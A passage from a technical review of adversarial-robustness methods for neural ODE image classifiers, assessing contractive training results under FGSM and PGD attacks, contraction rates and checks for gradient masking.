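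The loss of clean accuracy is easier to see with the non-expansive design, because it has no target to tune. This design lost 7.5 points on MNIST and 4.9 on FashionMNIST, but only 1.0 on SVHN, and it gained half a point on CIFAR-10. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST have a single linear layer before the block, so the block has to do most of the class separation. The networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 have three convolutional layers there, which can probably do much of it instead.

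Correcting the weights also doubles the training time, since the network is trained twice. The correction takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 one. The experiments used only one-step attacks, and the perturbations allowed on the colour images were small (0.005 is 1.3 brightness levels), so they don't show how much of the gain would remain under PGD or AutoAttack.

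### Contractive training

The general version of the contractivity penalty used by Zakwan and colleagues takes a lot of computation, because it needs the Jacobian at every state that the training images pass through. For a block with one convolutional layer, they derive a penalty on the weights that takes less computation. Each feature influences its own rate of change through one weight, which has to be negative enough to outweigh the feature's links to all other features. The slope of their activation function ranges from 0.1 to 1, so this must hold even when the feature's own effect is weakest and the links are strongest.

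In the image experiments, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03 rose from 36% to 66% on MNIST and from 11% to 26% on FashionMNIST, averaged over ten random seeds. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% and 88%. These results are better evidence than those for the other two methods because they include an iterated attack and compare fixed networks. But the budget is a tenth of the 0.3 that Yan and colleagues used on MNIST.

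It is less certain that contraction caused the improvement. The block runs only to T = 0.1, and the target contraction rate is 2, which by the paper's definition would shrink distances to 82% of their original size. The condition behind the penalty guarantees only a reduction to 90%, because it limits twice the symmetric part of the Jacobian. That guaranteed reduction would hardly explain a rise from 36% to 66%. The actual contraction may be much stronger, or the ordinary network may expand distances strongly, but the paper reports neither exponents nor logarithmic norms for the trained networks.

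Zakwan and colleagues also varied the target contraction rate from 0.1 to 15 and found that average accuracy barely changed, even under FGSM. If stronger contraction made these networks more robust, accuracy should have risen with the rate. One possible reason it didn't is that the trainable final layer has no limit on its norm, so it can undo a uniform contraction with larger weights. Measuring e^(λT) and the final layer's norm in both networks would test this.

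They also checked for masked gradients by testing the contractive network on adversarial images made for the ordinary one. On MNIST at 0.03, its accuracy was 89.3% on these transferred PGD images and 64.9% under a direct attack. The direct attack was stronger, unlike in the CIFAR-10 test of SODEF. This is evidence against masked gradients, but an even stronger attack could still exist. All three kinds of network also need to be tested with attacks adapted to them, which should differentiate through the solver's actual steps and include a gradient-free search.
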